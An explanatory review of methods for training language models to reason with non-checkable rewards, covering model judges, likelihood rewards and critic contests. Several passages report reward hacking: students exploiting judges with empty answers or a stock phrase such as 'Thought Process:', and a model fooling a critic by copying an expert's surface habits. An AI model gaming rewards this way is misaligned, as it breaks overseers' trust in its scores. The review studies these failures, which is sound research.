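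Lu and colleagues made more than 0.7 million such tasks from olympiad problems on a mathematics forum, programming problems without tests, and Fan and colleagues' textbook questions. They then continued training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had stopped improving on NVIDIA's 136,000 checkable problems. More training on those problems lowered the model's average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.79 percentage points. With the new tasks added, it rose by 2.27 points.

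The second run was longer (270 steps versus 156), but more steps on the old data would hardly have closed the gap, since that model was getting worse. Most of the tests were also not multiple-choice, so the model must have learned more than how to choose between options.

An alternative is to have the student write the missing steps and a model judge compare them with the original. When Lu and colleagues tried this on the mathematics tasks, a heavily trained 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on more than 83% of them, mainly because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from the beginning. It gained nothing from those tasks because it had no successes to learn from. A model that follows instructions better might succeed, but the researchers don't report testing one.

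The number of options also matters. With three, most tasks were too easy for the model, because it could look for flaws in the options instead of working out what was missing. With nine, the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on more than 70% of the tasks. Nine options also reduce the chance of a lucky guess to 11%. In the earlier example, where 40 of every 100 rationales are sound, about 14% of the rationales that pass would be faulty with nine options, compared with 23% with five.

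Ordinary web pages need more filtering. Lu and colleagues made 180,000 cybersecurity tasks from scraped pages and found that some of the missing passages could be guessed from the surrounding text without real reasoning. They dropped every task that the student solved in all 16 attempts. After 100 training steps, the average on three cybersecurity tests rose by 4.44 points, but most of the gain came from a threat-intelligence test that is itself multiple-choice.

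### Computing the answer with a program

When a question involves calculation, a model can write a program whose output serves as the reference answer. *Loong* (Huang, Rishabh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. Given some seed examples, a model writes a new question and a program that solves it. The system runs the program and stores the result. Another model answers the question in ordinary language, and a checker compares that answer with the stored result.

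The team first collected 8,729 seed examples in 12 fields, including chemistry, finance, logic and medicine. Some came from software manuals. One manual contains a line of code that tests whether a network of four points joined in a ring is "3-regular", meaning every point has three neighbours. GPT-4o-mini turned the code into a plain-English question. The answer is no, because each point has only two neighbours.

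The medical examples began as 1,192 patient notes, each with a quantity to calculate. GPT-4.1 wrote a program for each one. Of these, 1,117 programs ran without failing, and 916 of those gave the published answer. For the computational biology examples, of which only 51 were kept, a second model had to check that each program computed its answer, because a program can simply print an answer written into it.

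Running code removes arithmetic errors, but the program may still solve a different problem from the one in the text. If a model writes a dosing question that gives the patient's weight in pounds and a program that expects kilograms, the program will run without an error and return the wrong dose. The approach also works only for answers that can be calculated. A program can estimate kidney function from a blood test, but it can't determine whether a frail patient should start dialysis.

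### How many reference answers are wrong?

Nobody seems to know how many reference answers are wrong in the largest of these datasets. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their reference answers "may contain some noise" but report no error rate. Lu and colleagues report none for their answers or distractors. The closest direct measurement is still the one by Yeadon and colleagues, who faulted 16 of 99 answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Experts wrote that benchmark, and its questions are unusually hard, so the error rate could be higher or lower for answers that a model extracted from a web page.

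Several papers do report how often two answers to the same question disagree:

| Comparison | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: working medical program and published answer | 18% |
| Yuan and colleagues: Llama's response and reference answer, science questions, according to a model judge | 38% |
| Yu and colleagues: model's most common answer and its provisional answer | 41% |

These aren't error rates, because when two answers disagree, either or both may be wrong, and two matching answers may share a mistake. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the judge could also reject a response for poor reasoning. Still, this much disagreement is a reason not to assume the reference answers are correct.

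Sometimes the question itself is flawed. Yuan and colleagues give an example about five cards with letters and numbers on them and a rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The task is to find the minimum number of cards one must turn over to test the rule. This well-known logic puzzle can't be solved without knowing what the visible sides show, which the question leaves out, yet the dataset includes a one-word reference answer. Llama 3.3 70B rated 98% of the dataset's questions as high quality, but it also wrote those questions.

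An answer may also go beyond what its source supports. In NaturalReasoning, the model judges the page, writes the question and derives the answer in response to a single prompt. If it misunderstands the page, the error will probably affect all three tasks, and no later step checks the answer against the page. Extraction is safer in this respect because the question and answer were already paired in the source.

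Filtering for difficulty can raise the share of wrong reference answers, because a question with a wrong reference answer looks like a hard question. Akter and colleagues kept only the questions that a smaller model answered incorrectly. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and the smaller model matches 60% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, then of every 1,000 questions the filter keeps 380 with a right answer and 45 with a wrong one. The share of wrong answers rises from 5% to about 11%. Even so, the filter raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 65.8% to 68.0%, so the benefit of harder questions evidently outweighed the harm from any added errors.

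Ma and colleagues drop questions that the model fails eight times out of eight. This offers some protection, but it doesn't separate hard questions from those with wrong reference answers either. If the model has a 10% chance of giving the reference answer on each independent attempt, it will fail all eight times with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, whether the question is hard or the reference answer is wrong.

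An error in one dataset can also spread to others, because the datasets borrow from one another. Akter and colleagues use questions from NaturalReasoning. MegaScience includes 436,000 NaturalReasoning questions alongside the textbook questions, and Golden Goose builds on the textbook questions.

### Choosing an answer instead of producing one

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but they may teach a narrower skill. Fan and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on their textbook questions and another on Nemotron-Science, whose questions they describe as multiple-choice. The Nemotron-Science version scored higher on MMLU-Pro, with 62.9% against 55.5%. But on SciBench, which requires calculating a result with its unit, it scored 23.4%, compared with 44.1% for the textbook version and 43.0% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the Nemotron-Science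 solutions, which were much longer, so the question format may not explain the whole difference.

In a better-controlled test, Akter and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of multiple-choice and open questions, and another on the same mixture with the options removed. They discarded questions that made no sense without their options, such as one that began "Which of the following". The model trained without options averaged 56.9% over seven tests, compared with 55.7% for the other model, and did better even on some multiple-choice tests. Akter and colleagues suggest that it improved because it could no longer earn rewards by guessing. The gain is small, but removing the options takes almost no work.

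They also found that if a question does have options, the student should answer with only the letter. Requiring the full text as well lowered the average from 54.5% to 53.3%, presumably because exact matching rejected correct choices with slightly different wording.

These results are consistent with the success of Golden Goose. Akter and colleagues could remove the options because their answers were at most ten words long, short enough for a program to match. Lu and colleagues started with explanations that no program could check, and their realistic alternative was to leave the material unused.

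They hope to extend the method to law and medicine, where distractors will be harder to write because a different treatment plan, unlike a false chemical equation, may be acceptable. If each of eight distractors has a 1% chance of being a good answer, about 8% of the questions will have more than one good answer. The problem is worse for advice. Suppose GPT-5 removes the counsellor's suggestion of a month's silence from her reply about the brother's letter, and offers sending a short, warm note as one of the distractors. A student that picks the note gets no reward, although many counsellors would have suggested it.

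## How is a free-form answer scored against a reference?

A program can grade multiple-choice answers without interpreting prose, but the student only has to recognise the right answer. If the student writes its own answer, a developer can have a second model judge whether it means the same as the reference. A developer can also ignore the student's answer and measure the probability of the reference answer given the student's rationale. Neither method checks the reasoning itself.

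### A model that compares two answers

Ma and colleagues give two examples of a rule-based program rejecting correct answers. In the first, a student has to calculate the work done in pushing a box. The reference answer is 4.9 J and the student's is 4.9 N·m, which is the same because a joule is a newton-metre. In the second, the reference is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", and the student correctly states both partial pressures in a full sentence.

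Gemini can recognise such matches, but it costs too much to consult on every attempt in a large training run. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a judge with only 1.5 billion parameters to imitate it:

1. They reused Gemini-2.0-Flash's attempts at their questions, along with verdicts on whether those answers matched the reference.
2. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on this material. It learned to read a question, a reference answer and a student's final answer, then write a short rationale followed by "true" or "false".
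3. During reinforcement learning, a match earns the student a reward of 1, minus a penalty of up to 0.5 if its answer is much longer or shorter than the reference. A response without a recognisable final answer earns −0.5.

The length penalty discourages rambling, but it also restores some of the earlier rigidity, so the correct sentence about partial pressures would score only 0.5.

Ma and colleagues report that their judge agrees closely with Gemini, but this agreement doesn't measure how often either is right. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared the judge with human labels on 50 mathematical and 50 general questions, with eight responses to each. They measured how reliably it scored correct responses above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The judge got 0.69 on the general questions and 0.92 on mathematics, while a rule-based program got 0.61 and 0.95. The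 test was small and run by a team with a rival method, but 0.69 is unimpressive for a judge built for general questions.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, compared judges by subject on 3,989 questions from university courses and academic competitions. The reasoning model QwQ-32B answered the questions, and human experts labelled each response as matching the reference or not. The table gives the judges' scores, in percent, when they read the whole response and had to give a verdict almost immediately:

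| Judge | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C, trained to compare answers | 83.0 | 93.8 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, general-purpose | 78.2 | 86.7 | 89.5 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, general-purpose | 81.0 | 95.4 | 85.6 | 61.5 |

The trained judges did worst in mathematics, supposedly the easiest subject to check, perhaps because equivalent formulas can look very different at this level. The general-purpose models did worst in biology. According to Li and colleagues, trained judges tend to reject correct answers with unfamiliar wording, while general-purpose models recognise more of these but also accept more wrong ones. The judge that Ma and colleagues trained gave no valid verdicts in this setup, presumably because an eight-token limit left no room for its rationale.

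### How much judging error can training tolerate?

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) concludes from a review of 58 studies that a judge that makes random mistakes does much less harm than one whose mistakes the student can learn to cause.

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Let FP be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong one earns FP. The gap between them is

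J = 1 − FP − FN

One study in the review measured both rates on MATH-500. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was 0.90. A model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was 0.50.

Reinforcement learning compares each attempt with the average of its group, so learning depends on the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. As long as J is positive, correct answers still tend to earn more, and in theory the model learns in the right direction but more slowly. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowered J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. With half the rewards reversed, J was zero and the model learned nothing.

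Reward errors did more harm with other models and setups. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, even though J was still 0.4. In another study, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. At the same J, accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting correct ones.

The most optimistic results also need some caution because they come from Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a relative of the model in the 40% experiment, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. If a model can improve that much from random rewards, its progress with a faulty judge isn't good evidence that the judge was adequate.

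An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the response, such as a particular word. In an arithmetic experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded responses for containing "python", and the student's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When such a feature earned the reward only half the time, the student didn't learn to exploit it.

Real judges have similar weaknesses. Some accept a response that is just a colon. Llama-3-70B approved an average of 80.6% of wrong responses that contained only a symbol or a stock opening phrase, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. By the end of training with such a judge, one student wrote only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its responses. With another judge, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Fine-tuning the judge to reject the known tricks prevented these collapses, but newly discovered tricks still fooled the improved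 judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Wrong reference answers are also systematic errors, but the model being trained can't easily exploit them. When researchers replaced 10% of the reference answers in a mathematics set with the model's own mistakes, the trained model lost 1.5 points on average over five benchmarks, and it lost 9.8 when they replaced all of them. Moderate error rates in reference answers extracted from textbooks and web pages may therefore be tolerable, though nobody seems to have run this test outside mathematics.

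In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) studied the natural errors of twelve judges grading responses to medical, legal and financial requests. The judges used rubrics instead of a reference answer. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with these judges and had three leading models grade the results.

A judge's agreement with the three graders only roughly predicted how well its student would do. On the medical tasks, GPT oss 20B agreed with the graders more than Grok 4.20 did, but its student scored 0.37 and Grok's scored 0.46. The student of Gemma 4 26B, an open model, scored 0.45. Grading 1,000 tasks costs about $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three graders.

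However, the title overstates the case for cheap judges. The smallest student got worse when trained with the weakest judge. On the hard medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the graders about equally well, but training with Gemma gave one of the best results, while training with Qwen3 8B lowered the student's score. A systematic weakness in Qwen3 8B's judgments could explain this, but Plesner and colleagues didn't test for one, and they didn't repeat their runs in a controlled way.

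The balance changes if a developer uses the judge to filter answers for fine-tuning data. The teacher isn't training against the judge, so it can't learn the judge's weaknesses, but every wrong answer the judge accepts enters the training set. If 40 of every 100 answers are correct, the model judge from the MATH-500 study would keep about 34 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, while the rule would keep 36 correct answers and no wrong ones. So for answers that a rule can parse, it makes sense to apply the rule first and use a model to check only the answers it rejects. In reinforcement learning, one such combination in the review added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by only 6%.

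### The rationale as a hidden variable

To compute a likelihood score, a program replaces the student model's answer with the reference answer, then uses the model to calculate the probability that the reference answer follows the rationale. This takes one pass through the model and doesn't require a judge.

The theory treats the rationale as a hidden variable, which influences the answer but doesn't appear in the data. The data contain only a question x and a reference answer a, and many different rationales r could lead from one to the other. The probability of the answer is a sum over all of them:

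p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

The probability of the reference answer, p(a | x), is a sum over all possible rationales. Each term is the probability that the model writes a given rationale, multiplied by the probability that it then gives the reference answer. Ideally, training would maximise log p(a | x), but there are too many possible rationales to compute the sum, and estimating its logarithm from a few samples gives a biased result.

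Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, maximise a more convenient quantity. Their method, JEPO, relies on Jensen's inequality, by which the average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. If E means the average over rationales that the model writes from the question alone, then

log p(a | x) = log E[p(a | x, r)] ≥ E[log p(a | x, r)]

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the quantity they want to increase, and they can estimate this bound without bias from a few rationales.

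Suppose a model writes one of two rationales, each half the time. The reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after the first rationale and 0.1 after the second. The average probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. The logarithms of the two probabilities are −0.11 and −2.30, so their average, the bound, is −1.20.

The difference of 0.51 is a penalty for inconsistency. If both rationales gave the reference answer a probability of 0.5, the model would be right just as often, but the bound would be −0.69, with no penalty. Maximising the bound therefore favours improving the worst rationales. Raising the lower probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.35 to the bound, while raising the higher one from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.05, even though either change raises the average probability by 0.05.

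The penalty also disappears if the model ignores its rationale, because the reference answer then has the same probability whatever the rationale contains. A model can therefore satisfy the bound without learning to reason. *RLP* (2025), which applies the same inequality during pretraining, mentions this case in its proof.

JEPO trains a model as follows:

1. The model writes several rationales for a question, four in most of the experiments.
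2. The algorithm inserts the reference answer after each rationale and computes its probability.
3. Training makes a rationale more likely if the reference answer is more probable after it than after the others, and less likely if the reverse is true.
4. Training also makes the reference answer itself more likely after each rationale, as in supervised fine-tuning.

A refined version averages the probabilities of the sampled rationales before taking the logarithm. With two samples in the example above, this raises the bound from −1.20 to −0.95, and with more samples it approaches −0.69. The refined version worked better, and on MATH it gave about the same test accuracy as reinforcement learning with an automatic check.

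JEPO is more useful when a program can mark only some of the answers. Tang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 22,000 mathematics problems, at least 40% of which had reference answers that their program couldn't reliably check. JEPO could use all of these problems. On a test marked with the help of a model judge, the JEPO model did slightly better than one trained with the program's verdicts, especially on problems the program couldn't mark.

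### What the related methods change

Several methods use the probability of the reference answer, but they turn it into a reward in different ways:

| Method | Main difference |
|---|---|
| TRICE | Looks for rationales that fit the known answer, using a correctness check |
| JEPO | Scores ordinary rationales by the logarithm of the answer's probability |
| VeriFree | Uses the probability itself, without the logarithm |
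| RLPR | Averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens and subtracts the score without a rationale |
| Conditional Expectation Reward | Scores the student's own answer by how well it predicts the reference |

TRICE, an earlier method by Hoffman and colleagues, starts from the same sum over rationales. The bound becomes exact if the rationales come from p(r | x, a), the model's distribution over rationales given both the question and the answer. STaR's hints are one rough way to sample from a similar distribution. TRICE approximates p(r | x, a) with a random search, but Tang and colleagues point out that the search effectively filters rationales with a correctness check, so TRICE still needs one.

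*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) introduces VeriFree, which scores a rationale by the probability that the model gives the reference answer after it. Suppose that probability is 30%. With exact matching, the rationale would score 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest. VeriFree scores it 0.3 every time, which gives the same average with less noise.

Zhou and colleagues also object to the fourth step of JEPO, which trains the model to give the reference answer after every rationale, however bad. If a rationale concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, JEPO still makes "6" more likely after it, which could train the model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. VeriFree multiplies this part of the update by the probability of the reference answer, so a rationale that concludes there are 7 apples has little influence.

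They trained Qwen3-8B's base model on questions with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when Ma and colleagues' judge supplied the rewards.

Answers are limited to seven tokens because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unexpected word can make the score very low. Yu and colleagues give the example of a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, whose product is 0.006. If the first probability rises to 0.05, perhaps because the model slightly favors a synonym, the product is five times as large. RLPR instead uses the average of the token probabilities, which rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. Without this averaging, the trained model's score on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, was 33.5% instead of 55.4%.

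RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any rationale. If the model already gives the answer "yes" a probability of 0.6, a rationale that raises it to 0.7 scores only 0.1. On the 50 general questions with human labels, such probability scores separated correct from wrong responses much better than Ma and colleagues' judge did (about 0.90 versus 0.69).

The average of the token probabilities is not the probability of the answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 to nine of the ten tokens in a reference answer and 0.01 to the other, the word "not". The average is 0.90, even though the model gets the meaning backwards.

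The developers of the two methods disagree about how well VeriFree works. Yu and colleagues reproduced it on Qwen2.5-7B and measured an average of 49.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for Ma and colleagues' model and 53.6% for RLPR. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, VeriFree did better than training with the judge. Different base models or different ways of marking the tests could explain the disagreement. Gupta and Joshi note that the same method's scores vary between papers depending on who or what grades the answers.

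Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, return to scoring the student's own answer. Their method asks how probable the reference answer is after the kinds of rationale that tend to produce the student's answer. For a student's answer b and sampled rationales r₁, r₂ and so on, the reward is

Σ p(b | x, rⱼ) · p(a | x, rⱼ) / Σ p(b | x, rⱼ)

One of their examples is the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". Exact matching would reject "Quantum physics is not deterministic." Suppose the student has two rationales, one correct and one mistaken, with the following probabilities for each answer:

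| Answer | After the correct rationale | After the mistaken rationale |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (reference) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| "Quantum physics is not deterministic." | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| "Yes" | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The sentence scores (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.05) / 0.42, or about 0.48, while "Yes" scores about 0.06. The sentence scores well because the same rationale tends to lead to both the sentence and the reference answer, even though they share almost no words.

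The method also gives partial credit, which is not always deserved. In another example, where the reference answer to a counting problem is 14, a student's answer of 14 scored 0.75, 13 scored 0.31, and 94 scored almost 0. An answer of 13 may come from a nearly correct count, but it is still wrong. Even so, Xiao and colleagues report that training on general questions with their reward led to a higher average score than training with exact matching, rules, VeriFree or Ma and colleagues' judge.

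### Short answers and long proofs

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared most of these rewards under the same conditions by training two models with 3 billion parameters on short mathematics answers, long proofs and general instructions.

They couldn't check the proofs automatically, so they measured *perplexity*, which shows how uncertain the model is about each token of the reference proof. A perplexity of 3 is equivalent to choosing between three equally likely tokens, and lower is better. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

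| Reward | MATH accuracy | Perplexity on proofs | Length of rationale before a proof, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.2% | 3.27 | 226 |
| Automatic answer check | 55.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 2.77 | 5 |
| Probability, as in VeriFree | 56.5% | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average token probability, as in RLPR | 57.4% | 2.78 | 10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no rationale | 18.3% | 2.77 | 5 |

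For short answers, every reward gave about the same accuracy as the automatic check when the model chose its most probable token at each step. When the model sampled its answers at random instead, accuracy fell to 44.2% with the log-probability reward but stayed at 55.4% with the automatic check. Log-probability rewards discourage the model from giving any plausible answer a probability near zero, so it is more likely to sample a wrong one.

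On the proofs, the model learned nothing from the plain probability reward, because the exact wording of a long text is extremely improbable. At the untrained model's average uncertainty, a proof of 200 tokens has a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁰³. Every rationale therefore gets a reward of practically zero, so the algorithm can't use the rewards to rank them. Logarithms turn these tiny numbers into manageable ones, and training with the log-probability reward did reduce the model's perplexity.

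On long proofs, the log-probability reward lowered perplexity only to the level of supervised fine-tuning on the proofs alone, and the rationale shrank to five tokens of formatting. The model had stopped reasoning and learned to imitate the reference text. Kwiatkowski and colleagues count this as good performance when they present log-probability as the one reward that performs well in every setting. JEPO had almost the same outcome, with a perplexity of 2.78 and rationales of 14 tokens.

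Part of the reason was that, in the untrained models, a shorter rationale tended to make the reference answer more probable. Training therefore pushed towards shorter rationales from the start. The rationales later grew longer again for short answers, but never for proofs. Penalising short ones kept the rationales long but made the results worse. One possible explanation is that a long answer gives the model enough room to work things out as it writes, so a separate rationale adds little.

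Tang and colleagues had a better result on similar proofs. JEPO eventually predicted the reference text better than supervised fine-tuning did, but their training ran about ten times as long, with larger batches. So rationales might help with long answers if a developer can do much more training. Both teams measured only how well their models predicted the reference proofs, not whether the models could write valid proofs themselves.

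### Different wording and faulty reasoning

A correct answer can score badly if it is written differently from the reference. If a rationale ends with "so the work is 4.9 N·m", the model will probably give the reference answer "4.9 J" a low probability, and the rationale loses most of its reward. Tang and colleagues found indirect evidence of this in their experiment with 22,000 problems. Reinforcement learning with the checking program made the model more accurate, but it didn't make the reference answers more probable, presumably because the model was learning to give correct answers in other forms.

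One remedy is to collect several correct versions of each reference answer. Zhou and colleagues did this for 12,000 mathematics problems by sampling answers from a stronger model and keeping those that a program confirmed. Training with the extra versions improved VeriFree only slightly, which suggests that wording isn't a serious problem for short mathematical answers. This result is weak evidence about other subjects, where correct answers vary more and no program can confirm the alternatives.

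Averaging over tokens, as in RLPR, reduces the effect of an unexpected word. Conditional Expectation Reward handles differences in wording more directly, but it depends on the student model having learned that two answers are equivalent. If the model hasn't learned that a joule is a newton-metre, it may have no rationale that makes both answers likely.

None of these remedies would help with the brother's letter, because a good answer can differ from the counsellor's in substance as well as wording. A thoughtful rationale that leads to different advice makes the counsellor's reply very improbable, so it gets a low score.

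Faulty reasoning is a more basic problem, because a likelihood score measures how well a rationale predicts the reference answer, not whether the rationale is sound. In the train example, the rationale with two canceling errors makes the reference answer almost certain, so it scores as well as a correct one. A rationale that starts from 17:15 would score just as well. RLPR subtracts the score without a rationale, which removes the credit for answers the model could have guessed anyway, but both of these rationales would keep most of their reward.

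A judge that compares final answers would accept both rationales too. But the likelihood score avoids some of the judge's weaknesses, since an empty response or a stock phrase doesn't make a specific reference answer more probable. Gupta and Joshi describe VeriFree as trading the wrong acceptances of a model judge for the wrong rejections of exact matching. That is often a good trade for a developer collecting rationales, who can try again after a wrong rejection, whereas a wrongly accepted rationale becomes training data. It is a worse trade when every good rationale leads to an answer that differs from the reference, because more attempts won't help.

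## Can reasoning be recovered from expert answers and ordinary text?

Good essays, reports and letters of advice are plentiful, but their authors rarely recorded their reasoning. Some researchers use a likelihood score to search for reasoning that makes the existing text more probable. Others train a model until a critic can't distinguish its answers from an expert's, or have a model write short rationales between the words of ordinary web pages.

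### Searching for a rationale that fits the text

Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, start with a request x and a good response y, such as a story prompt and a popular story. They look for the rationale z that leaves a language model least surprised by y. Their measure of surprise is perplexity, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues also used for proofs:

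PPL(y | x, z) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, z, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Here T is the number of tokens in y. The best rationale, z*, is the one with the lowest perplexity:

z* = argmin PPL(y | x, z)

Nobody can test every possible rationale, so the method revises a draft piece by piece:

1. A language model reads the request and the response, and drafts the thinking that might have led from one to the other.
2. For one paragraph of the draft, the model writes several more detailed versions. It still has the request, the response and the rest of the draft in view.
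3. A program puts each version into the draft in turn and computes the perplexity of the response.
4. The version with the lowest perplexity replaces the paragraph, unless the original did better.
5. The search moves on to another paragraph, and stops when the perplexity reaches a target or the rounds run out.

In the example of the brother's letter, the counsellor's reply advises a month's silence. Suppose one paragraph of the draft is "I should think about when to reply", and the perplexity of her reply is 9. Adding that a quick answer might be an angry one lowers the perplexity to 8, while a version that favours a short, warm note raises it to 10. The search keeps the version about anger. For a reply of 200 tokens, the drop from 9 to 8 makes the whole text about 17 billion times more probable.

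A rationale that quoted the reply would do even better. The prompt therefore has the model state that it won't copy the reply, although the rationale may end with an outline or rough draft of it. This is a weak safeguard, because Peng and colleagues found that forbidding a model to reveal an answer didn't make its rationale any less dependent on that answer.

Wang and colleagues took stories from a Reddit forum, using readers' votes as a rough guide to quality. They added out-of-copyright books, for which GPT-4o invented suitable requests, and existing collections of chatbot conversations and long responses. The search produced 20,000 rationales for 16,000 requests. They mixed these with 17,000 public rationales, mainly about mathematics, code and science, and fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the result. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o marked the writing:

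| Training data or model | LongBench-Write (very long texts) | HelloBench (creative tasks) | WritingBench (average of six fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rationales only | 82.9 | 73.7 | 62.7 |
| Public rationales and first drafts | 83.2 | 84.5 | 68.0 |
| Public rationales and revised drafts | 91.3 | 87.5 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 83.1 | 87.6 | 75.7 |

The revisions clearly helped, most of all with very long texts. The effect of the first drafts is harder to judge because they were added to the training set together with thousands of good texts to imitate, and the experiments don't include a model trained on those texts without rationales.

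Some of the benefit may also come from how the reasoning is phrased. The prompts encouraged expressions such as "hmm" and "wait", and when Wang and colleagues removed that instruction, the score for literature and arts fell from 70.6 to 62.0.

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that rationales affect writing. Qwen3-8B's score on a creative writing test rose from 25.7 to between 26.3 and 31.8 when it was given rationales from three stronger models to work from.

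Their own method uses the known good text only to compute rewards, so the model can't see it while reasoning. They first fine-tune the model on 20,000 rationales from Qwen3-32B. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model earns two kinds of reward:

- It gets credit for each step that contains an expression such as "wait" or "let me think" and makes the reference text more probable. The size of the increase doesn't matter, and the credit levels off as such steps accumulate.
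- It gets a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of rival attempts at the same request that leave the reference text less probable.

Ranking the attempts avoids the problem that any particular long text has a probability close to zero. On WritingBench, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 75.1 to 76.6 after fine-tuning and to 78.2 after reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 49.6 to 71.3 after fine-tuning and to 72.1 after reinforcement learning, so nearly all of its gain came from imitating a larger model during fine-tuning.

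When Jiang and colleagues replaced the likelihood rewards with rubric scores, Qwen3-8B reached 76.4. The likelihood rewards did somewhat better than the rubric in this one comparison, but they are still a rough guide to quality. Their ranking of responses had a Kendall correlation of 0.54 with the rankings of strong model judges, which means the two rankings put about 77% of pairs in the same order.

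### A contest with the expert

A good answer to an open question may share few words with the expert's. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) therefore replaces the likelihood score with a critic. The model writes a rationale and an answer. The critic receives the question, the model's answer and the expert's answer, but not the rationale. It reasons about which answer is the expert's, then picks one or declares a tie. The method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what to reward from examples of expert behaviour.

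The two rewards use the same indicator, 1(…), as STaR's objective:

R(critic) = 1(picks the expert's answer) + τ_c · 1(tie)

R(model) = 1(critic picks the model's answer) + τ_m · 1(tie)

In the mathematics experiments, the reward for a tie was 0.55 for the critic (τ_c) and 0.6 for the model (τ_m). If the two answers are equally good, a critic that guesses gets 0.5 on average, so it does better to declare a tie. The model then gets a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. On DeepMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, the smallest model scored 41.3% with the tie option and 38.6% without it.

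The same language model plays both roles. The table compares this contest with other ways of training Qwen2.5 models on the same expert answers. Solving a puzzle means finding an arithmetic expression that equals 24. The last column shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to a published one.

| Training | Puzzles (1.5 billion parameters) | DeepMath (7 billion) | Poetry (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
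| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning on answer-shown rationales | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| Contest with a critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Automatic check | 57.7% | 66.2% | none exists |

Training with the contest worked nearly as well as training with an automatic check on the puzzles, where a critic can easily test an expression, but fell well short on DeepMath. The contest might be most useful for poetry, where it did far better than the alternatives when GPT-5 judged the results.

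The comparison is a little unfair to likelihood rewards, though. Cai and colleagues tried two versions and reported the better one. One version gave the same minimum reward whenever the expert's answer had a probability below about 1 in 22,000. Practically any poem is far less probable than that, so practically all rationales for poems got the same reward.

Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than with an automatic check, and the contest also needed more steps. The extra training time seems reasonable where no automatic check exists.

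The more serious worry is that the model earns its reward when the critic mistakes its reply for the expert's, even if the reply is worse. If the counsellor always opens with her client's first name and writes in short paragraphs, the critic could recognise her replies from these habits alone, and the model could fool it by copying them while giving poor advice.

Cai and colleagues saw something similar in training. The model cycled through tricks, returning to old ones once the critic no longer detected them. They therefore drew half of the critic's training cases from a store of earlier answers. Without this store, the smallest model's score on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Rewards on the poetry task still swung up and down even when the store was used.

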